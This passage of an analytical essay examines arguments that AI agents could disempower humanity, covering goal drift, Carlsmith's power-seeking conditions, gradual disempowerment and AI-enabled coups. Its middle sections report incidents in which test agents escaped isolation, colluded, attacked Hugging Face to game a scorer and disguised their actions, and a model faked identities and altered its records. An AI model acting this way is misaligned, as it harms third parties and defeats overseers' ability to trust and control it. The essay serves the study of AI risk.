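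Studies like this also have trouble separating goals from ability. A model that fails to reach the goal may not be pursuing it, or may be bad at mazes. A model with some other goal might also behave perfectly in a test because doing so served that goal. Researchers have made more progress on the first problem. Arghal and colleagues cite work by Tom Everitt and others, who took a model's abilities into account and found that goal-directedness was distinct from performance and carried over from one task to another.

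### Drift and muddle

Persistence requires a system to keep its goal when something else competes for its attention. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents an explicit goal and then exposed them to pressure towards competing objectives. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional software around it, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the fragments of words that language models process), but every model tested drifted to some extent. As the text grew longer, models also became more likely to copy patterns from earlier in it, and this tendency correlated with drift.

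Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and newer ones may well do better. But the agents in this study had an instruction to follow. The disempowerment argument depends on a system that keeps a goal after its owner has withdrawn it, which these experiments didn't test.

Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail in a consistent direction, as they would if they were pursuing the wrong goal, or in a different way each time. They compared a model's answers over repeated attempts at the same problem. In the simplest version of their measure, the average squared error has two parts:

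error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their own average. Suppose a shop will take £1,000 in sales tomorrow. A system that always forecasts £1,100 has an incoherence of 0, because it makes the same mistake every time. A system that forecasts £1,100 half the time and £900 the other half is also always £100 off, but it has an incoherence of 1 because its mistakes have no consistent direction.

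Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models weren't consistently more coherent, and in several experiments they were less so. These results count against the expectation that more capable systems will automatically become single-minded optimisers. They also suggest that a failure during a long task may look more like an industrial accident than the sustained pursuit of a bad goal.

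However, incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. If bias<sup>2</sup> falls from 60 to 10 and variance from 40 to 20, the total error falls from 100 to 30, but incoherence rises from 40% to 67%. A system can also use inconsistent methods while its goal stays the same. A weak chess player may lose each game in a different way and still want to win every time. The study is therefore evidence against the idea that long reasoning makes a system's behaviour more coherent, but it doesn't show that the system has no stable goal.

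Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, raise a more basic doubt about persistence. A language model by itself keeps no record of earlier conversations, gives different answers to the same question, and can respond very differently to small changes in wording. Its only access to the world is through text or similar data. They argue that these properties make it hard to tell whether we are dealing with the same agent as before, let alone whether it has kept its goal. Developers can add a memory, but then the agent's apparent persistence depends on what the memory contains and on any edits or cuts to it.

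This is a good objection to treating a language-model agent like a person whose concerns persist from day to day. It is less reassuring about what a group of such agents can do, because a project can outlast the agents working on it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gave an unusually clear example.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on hacking exercises. It meant to keep them isolated from each other, but some found a way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

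Because of a mistake in the test, many of the agents had received exercises that were impossible to solve in the required way. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. They had already worked out the answers, but believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for getting the answers improperly. (METR infers what agents believed from their actions and written reasoning.) METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face's systems mainly to find clues about the scorer, rather than to steal answers.

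The agents were very flexible. When one approach failed, they tried others, and they built shared tools and divided the work among themselves. They were also more persistent as a group than Perrier and Bennett's objection might suggest. The agent that started the main message board later sent its notes to another agent, which had the same exercise and a much larger budget. The second agent then coordinated the work of hundreds of others.

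About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI called its "highly-persistent internal model" and didn't intend to release. OpenAI removed some details of how it trained and used this model from METR's account. The other agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test. The incident therefore shows that developers can build very persistent agents, but not how persistent a typical commercial product is.

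Unity is harder to judge. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it, so the group could concentrate on one project. But the agents also duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict. Some volunteered for experiments that might ruin their own chances of passing to provide information for the rest, which an agent that wanted only its own passing score would have no reason to do.

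Some of these agents may have volunteered because they had little to lose. Agents that recruited volunteers often looked for ones with little budget left, and at least one recruiter argued that the agent it approached could no longer pass anyway. But this doesn't explain why the volunteers helped at all. METR found that agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", and an OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. The agents may therefore have had a somewhat wider goal than their own scores, or just a habit of answering requests from other agents.

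### Drastic means for a narrow goal

The motive that METR found is useful to defenders of the disempowerment argument. A passing score on an exercise is a very narrow goal, and an agent has little use for one after the test. Yet hundreds of agents attacked another company's computers to get one, even though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment. They did much less damage in July than the hypothetical agent that strips the world of resources for the sake of one shop, but they are a real example of a narrow goal leading to wide-ranging means.

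The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another example in August 2026, which Fourie (2026) summarises in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created several false identities and tried to persuade a person to approve harmful code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look innocent. The system treated a person as an obstacle, as Soares's argument predicts, although it was still pursuing the goal it had been set.

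Critics can also argue that wanting to understand a scorer doesn't suggest an aim that would outlast the test. The agents wanted to deceive the scorer, and in the cases METR saw, their reasoning about altering their records never mentioned deceiving humans. They did seek a kind of power, since gaining access to other computers was useful to them. This supports what Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents will pursue some of the things that help with their goals. It is much weaker evidence for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because the agents showed no interest in controlling what humans do in general.

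I would give both arguments some weight, because they answer different questions. The incidents count against the idea that an agent with a narrow goal will use only modest means, but they leave it uncertain whether current agents have the long horizon and lasting goals that would make an attempt to disempower humanity worthwhile. The attack lost momentum after many of the agents stopped running, but that isn't evidence that their goals had lapsed, because an agent that has been switched off can't pursue any goal, even a very long-term one.

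The critics' argument also depends on agents remaining unable to do much harm in the time available. In the earlier model, an agent with a short horizon could still find it worthwhile to try to gain power if it was capable enough to do so quickly. Deceiving only an automatic scorer can also be harmful if people rely on the same records to see what an agent has done. About 7% of the records METR examined contained small-scale actions that the agents had successfully disguised.

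### How much can we learn from incidents?

Before either incident, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) had warned against relying on such stories. It compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. It argued that the ape researchers had relied too much on anecdotes, credited the animals too readily with human traits, and lacked a clear theory of what they were looking for. For example, a chimpanzee called Nim seemed to form sentences in sign language, but when his trainers studied the films, they found that he was often copying signs they had just made.

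The later incidents answer part of this warning. METR's investigators had about 1,300 records of what agents did and wrote, far more than a few striking conversations. They also didn't set up the impossible exercises to tempt the agents into misbehaving; the exercises were impossible by accident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents did things their users didn't want, escaped from tests or made up results. It is no longer plausible that such behaviour appears only in stories researchers invented to produce it.

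We can't estimate how common the behaviour is from 44 incidents without also knowing how many times agents did similar work without any trouble. The 700 agents in one attack were reading each other's messages, and most were copies of one model, so they don't count as 700 independent observations.

The danger of crediting AI systems with human traits also remains. METR's investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They found that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. METR also didn't investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

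In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a major warning shot and suggested that it might be the last one we get. A reader replied that the system might simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer were useful ways to do that. Even if the reader is right, the incident would be no less of a warning, since an agent that tries too hard can also do great harm. But the attack would then be weaker evidence about what such agents want in the long run.

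Experiments could help separate these possibilities. Researchers could give identical agents solvable and unsolvable exercises, and let only some of them communicate, much as Arghal and colleagues compared the same grid with and without a key. They could also test whether the agents' goals outlast the task by telling some agents that they had passed, leaving them running with whatever access they had gained, and seeing whether they stopped.

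## What arguments remain once the ambiguity is removed?

At least three kinds of argument support the conclusion that AI will disempower humanity without changing the meaning of "agent". One uses strong agency throughout, another adds a bridge premise to weak agency, and a third needs no unified AI agent. Evidence can affect these arguments differently. For example, finding that AI agents stop working as soon as they learn that they have passed a test would weaken one argument and hardly affect another.

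### Strong agency throughout

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith lists what has to be true for an AI system to "go rogue", his term for seeking power in harmful ways that nobody intended. Four conditions concern its agency:

- Agentic planning: it can search for plans, choose between them and carry them out.
- Planning-driven behaviour: its planning controls what it does in the case at hand.
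- Execution coherence: it carries out the plan it chose instead of dropping it for something else.
- Consideration of rogue options: its search includes a plan for taking power. This requires strategic awareness, but even a system that has it might never consider such a plan.

Some part of the system must also care about outcomes in the world, and care about them over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. Finally, going rogue must look better to the system overall than anything else it could do.

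The first of the six steps in Carlsmith's 2021 report allowed the system's objectives to be short-term, so the condition about time is an important addition. The conditions on the new list still do not amount to complete strong agency, because they do not include wide scope or a single ordering of all outcomes.

With these conditions, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some advanced AI systems will meet the conditions on agency and motivation.
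2. At least one of them will judge that trying to take power over humanity is its best option.
3. A system that meets the conditions and makes this judgement will try.
4. If such systems try, at least one will succeed, and humanity will never regain control.

It follows that humanity will be disempowered. The third premise is nearly true by definition, because planning controls what such a system does, but the other three need evidence.

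Carlsmith thinks the first premise describes the default path of AI development. Companies want systems that can run experiments or whole businesses, and such systems would have most of the properties on his list. He is less sure about the time horizon. He sees no strong commercial case for systems that care about the unlimited future, and expects many jobs to be too short to make large-scale power-seeking worthwhile. But managing a retirement portfolio requires a longer view, and a long horizon could also arise by accident. For example, a system trained to be harmless might come to care about preventing harm centuries from now.

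He finds the second premise much less clear, and says he left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. Besides knowing that power would be useful to the system, we have to know how much it likes its best ordinary option (its satisfaction), how much it wants what power would bring (its ambition), how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get power (its inhibition), and how much it dislikes the result of a failed attempt (its failure aversion).

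Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but would then have to live abroad under a false name. We can write her choice as a formula. If *p* is her chance of success, she steals the money only if:

*p* × (*A* − *I*) + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *S*

*A* is how much she values life with the money, *I* is how much she minds lying and stealing, *F* is the value to her of failing, and *S* is the value to her of keeping her job. Suppose *A* is 120, *I* is 40, *F* is −60 and *S* is 50. With an even chance of success, the attempt is worth 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 60 = 10, so she keeps her job. She would need a chance of success above about 79% to prefer stealing. If success were certain, the attempt would be worth 80.

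The traditional case for expecting AI systems to seek power is often based on a system that is certain, or almost certain, to succeed. Carlsmith points out that this makes the argument much simpler. The system has little reason to consider the risk of failure, and if it has many routes to power, it can probably find one that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. It will then seek power if it prefers a world it controls to its best alternative.

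However, having many routes to power helps only if the system is averse to particular methods. A system averse to lying can look for an honest route, but one averse to people losing control of their future can't avoid that result by choosing another route, because every successful route leads to it. Proponents must therefore also show that at least one capable system will give human control too little weight. Showing that takeover would be easy doesn't establish this, which is the gap Thorstad finds between power being useful and systems pursuing it catastrophically.

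Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the circumstances of the attempt. Carlsmith thinks it is disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent agent could take over alone, especially if AI improves very fast. However, slightly weaker AI systems would already exist, and people could use them to strengthen computer security and watch for suspicious behaviour. But if one company's AI rebelled and people asked a rival company's AI for help, that AI might join the rebellion or rebel separately. Carlsmith therefore expects human control to depend eventually on powerful AI systems not wanting to take over, or on people continuing to stop them.

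### Weak agency with a bridge

The second argument starts from a premise that almost everyone accepts:

1. Advanced AI systems will be weak agents.
2. If advanced AI systems are weak agents, some of them will try to take power over humanity.
3. If some of them try, at least one will succeed, and humanity will never regain control.

This argument is also valid if "try" means the same thing in both premises. It depends almost entirely on the second, bridging premise, which can be argued for in two ways.

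A *competence bridge* is the argument that weak agents will have to become strong ones to finish long and difficult tasks. If this is true, it supports the claim that strong agents will exist. The defender still needs the premise, from the argument about strong agency, that at least one of them will judge taking power to be its best option.

A *direct bridge* is an argument that some systems will seek power over humanity without ever becoming strong agents, so they would "try" only in the weak sense. This could happen if training gave a system a habit of gaining access to as many computers as possible, or if a system were capable enough to take control within a single short task. The direct bridge is most plausible as an argument for extinction, because it is easier to see how such a system could do great damage than how it could keep control afterwards.

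Tests of how easily people can redirect an agent are relevant to the competence bridge. To support the direct bridge, however, researchers would have to find that systems with short-lived goals take more access than their tasks require, and that this excess grows as the systems become more capable. A single incident, such as the attack on Hugging Face, provides little evidence about that trend.

### Losing control gradually

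*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humanity could lose control without any AI system trying to take it. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and because these systems need people to function.

Shops sell coffee because consumers have money to spend, and most consumers have money because someone needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and that for more than a century about 60% of the economy's output has gone to pay for labour. If AI systems did the work, money would by default no longer go mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want.

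The argument has four premises:

1. AI will become more competitive than people in nearly every kind of work and decision-making.
2. If it does, competition will lead companies and states to replace people with AI.
3. Once institutions no longer need people, they will drift away from what people want.
4. People will fail to stop this drift before it becomes irreversible.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems could together leave people unable to influence their future, even if each system did what its owner asked at every stage. A bank might use one to approve loans because it made better decisions than the staff, and a ministry might use another to draft laws because rival countries were doing so.

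They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than today but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy. Relative disempowerment meets the definition of disempowerment used here if people can no longer reverse it. A comfortable population might not notice that it had lost this ability until it tried to change something.

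The third premise is the hardest to assess, because nobody has seen a society that could function without its people. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can become less responsive to citizens whose taxes they don't need. This is some evidence that dependence matters. Norway is a possible counterexample, since it has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, but it also still taxes its citizens heavily. Pensioners are another reason for doubt, since most do no paid work and states still look after them, partly because they vote.

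One could reply that votes have power only because officials, police officers and soldiers act on the results, and because a leader who ignored an election would risk their refusing to obey. Pensioners benefit from that protection without providing it. If machines took over those jobs, an election would matter only as long as the machines, or the people who controlled them, complied with the result.

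Kulveit and colleagues also argue that attempts to repair one institution can weaken another. Suppose a state taxes AI companies and uses the money to pay everyone an income. People can still buy what they want, but they now depend on the state's payments, while the state no longer depends on their taxes. Income alone therefore won't preserve their political influence, and they would need some other leverage over the state, though this doesn't show that redistribution is a mistake.

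This argument uses "alignment" more broadly than Dung's does. Kulveit and colleagues call an economy or a state aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want, whether or not it is trying to do anything. So even if every AI system were aligned in Dung's sense, the economy might still not be aligned in theirs.

Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how likely this outcome is, but they quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who believes there is a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. This is his personal judgement, and it concerns the most extreme form of disempowerment.

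### People who use AI to seize power

People could also use AI to take control from everybody else. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators now need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that a traditional coup requires many conspirators, while a small group with highly advanced AI might need hardly any.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* argues that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to plot a coup. It identifies three dangers. AI workers could be loyal only to the head of an institution, AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people could have exclusive access to the abilities needed for a coup.

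*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how an automated army could make this easier. An elected leader might use it to stay in office, or the company that built it might keep a way to control it. A foreign enemy could also take over the army through a cyber-attack, which would strengthen the attacker's forces and weaken the victim's.

A group might also gain power by growing faster than its rivals. If two economies double in size every year and one is a year ahead, it will always be twice as large. But if each doubling takes less time than the one before, the same one-year lead will make it more than twice as large, and the ratio will keep rising. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a leading country or company could use such a temporary advantage to gain permanent dominance.

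This argument needs three premises:

1. AI will be able to do the work for which rulers now need many people's cooperation.
2. A small group will gain control of such AI and use it to seize power.
3. Its rule will last, and nobody else will be able to end it.

If a few people still choose the future, part of humanity remains in control, so the conclusion should be that nearly everyone, rather than humanity as a whole, would be disempowered. The third premise also requires much more than a successful coup. Loyal machines might prevent a rebellion, but the rulers could still quarrel, die without an agreed successor or lose a war.

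One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that such a coup could also make it easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust their AI systems and couldn't easily use other people to control them. A human plot could plausibly end in an AI takeover this way, but only if the systems had some reason to betray the plotters, so the argument again needs the premises about strong agency.

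Gradual disempowerment and human-led coups don't support the original argument that misaligned AI systems will *try* to disempower humanity, because both could happen even if every AI system were obedient and none had a goal that outlasted its task. Someone who answers doubts about AI agency by pointing to automated armies gives a new reason to expect disempowerment but no longer defends the agency premise.

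### What the ambiguity does to an estimate

Suppose someone is 95% confident that advanced AI systems will be agents, because she counts anything with weak agency as one. She is then asked how likely disempowerment would be if they were agents. She imagines the artificial manager that acts to prevent its own replacement, and says 30%. Her estimate is:

0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285

The 95% concerns weak agents and the 30% concerns strong ones. To keep them apart, she needs two more numbers. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that some of these weak agents will also be strong agents, and a 5% chance of disempowerment if none of them are. Her estimate becomes:

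0.95 × (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.1425

The numbers are invented, but confusing the two senses has exactly doubled her estimate. The size of the error depends on how dangerous she thinks weak agents are when no strong agents exist:

| Chance of disempowerment if AI agents are only weak | Overall estimate |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 11.4% |
| 5% | 14.25% |
| 15% | 19.95% |
| 30% | 28.5% |

In the last row, weak agents are as dangerous as strong ones, so it no longer matters that she confused the two. A direct bridge would have to show that they are equally dangerous. Someone who believes in a competence bridge would instead raise the 40%. Raising it to 80% and leaving the danger from weak agents at 5% would give an estimate of 23.75%.

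With these numbers, the danger from weak agents affects the estimate more than the chance of strong agency does. Raising the danger by ten percentage points adds 5.7 points to the estimate, while raising the chance of strong agency by the same amount adds about 2.4. So people who seem to disagree about whether AI systems will "really" be agents may mostly disagree about how much harm those systems could do without strong agency.

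She must also decide which routes to disempowerment her figures cover. If the 5% covers only takeovers by AI, she might raise it to 20% after thinking about automated armies and the gradual loss of control. Leaving the other figures unchanged, her estimate would rise to 22.8%. She would have good reason to worry more, but no new reason to expect AI systems to seek power. (Those routes would also exist in a world with strong agents, so she might have to raise the 30% as well.)

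### What each argument implies for design

If the danger comes from strong agency, developers could reduce the risk by removing one of the conditions that power-seeking requires. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) hold that dangerous agency needs intelligence, the ability to act in the world and goal-directedness. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would be intelligent but have very little ability to act and no goals.

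The system would have two parts. A world model would generate theories to explain what people have observed, and an inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. A retailer could ask how likely a new shop in Leeds was to make a profit, and the system would give her a probability. It wouldn't store her question afterwards or have a preference about whether she opened the shop.

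Bengio and colleagues want to train the system so that each question has a single correct probability, given the theories and the evidence. The system then couldn't choose an answer because of how it might affect the retailer. To prevent self-fulfilling predictions, such as a forecast that changes an election, users could ask what would happen in a world where the system didn't exist.

The design would also separate what people say from what is true. If the training data contained the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", a system that learned to imitate people might repeat it. The Scientist AI would treat the sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it, and estimate separately whether it was true.

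This is a research plan, and its guarantees apply to an ideal system. A real system would only approximate the correct probabilities. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, but nobody knows how much computing power would be enough to rule out hidden goals.

They also acknowledge that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. If she replaced herself with a simple program, the program and the system together could pursue a goal for months. *LLMs as a planning overhang* points out a related danger. An agent that plans badly would normally have little influence, but could become much more effective by consulting AI systems that plan and forecast well without goals of their own.

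Carlsmith agrees that systems without the dangerous properties could do a lot of useful intellectual work. Looking for hidden weaknesses in software, for example, doesn't seem to require a long horizon. He also thinks developers can make agents safer without removing their agency, by changing what the agents want or limiting what they can do. Societies similarly prevent crime by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with. In the formula above, the employee becomes less likely to steal if her company pays her better or improves its security, even if she is no more honest than before.

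If the competence bridge holds, a system without strong agency can't finish the longest tasks by itself. Companies would have to leave long-term planning to people or accept the danger of strong agency, and those that left it to people might lose customers to rivals that didn't. Bengio and colleagues expect that some companies will build agents anyway, so they suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance were too high. They add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent might find a way around it.

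If the direct bridge holds, giving agents short-lived goals won't be enough, because an agent could still do something drastic before its task ends. Developers would also have to limit agents' access to money, computers and other people's systems.

Removing agency does much less to prevent gradual disempowerment. A system with no goals could still replace a bank's analysts or a minister's advisers, and it might do so sooner if it gave better answers. Kulveit and colleagues instead suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, restricting what AI systems can own, and taxing the revenue they generate. They expect these limits to be mostly temporary, because companies and countries could gain a great deal by evading them. They also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

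Preventing a human-led coup can conflict with preventing an AI takeover. People have reason to want AI systems that give up any goal as soon as their owner tells them to, since this helps prevent a takeover. But if an automated army worked this way, its owner could remove its refusal to help him seize power. People who want to prevent a coup therefore have reason to want an army that refuses some of its owner's orders.
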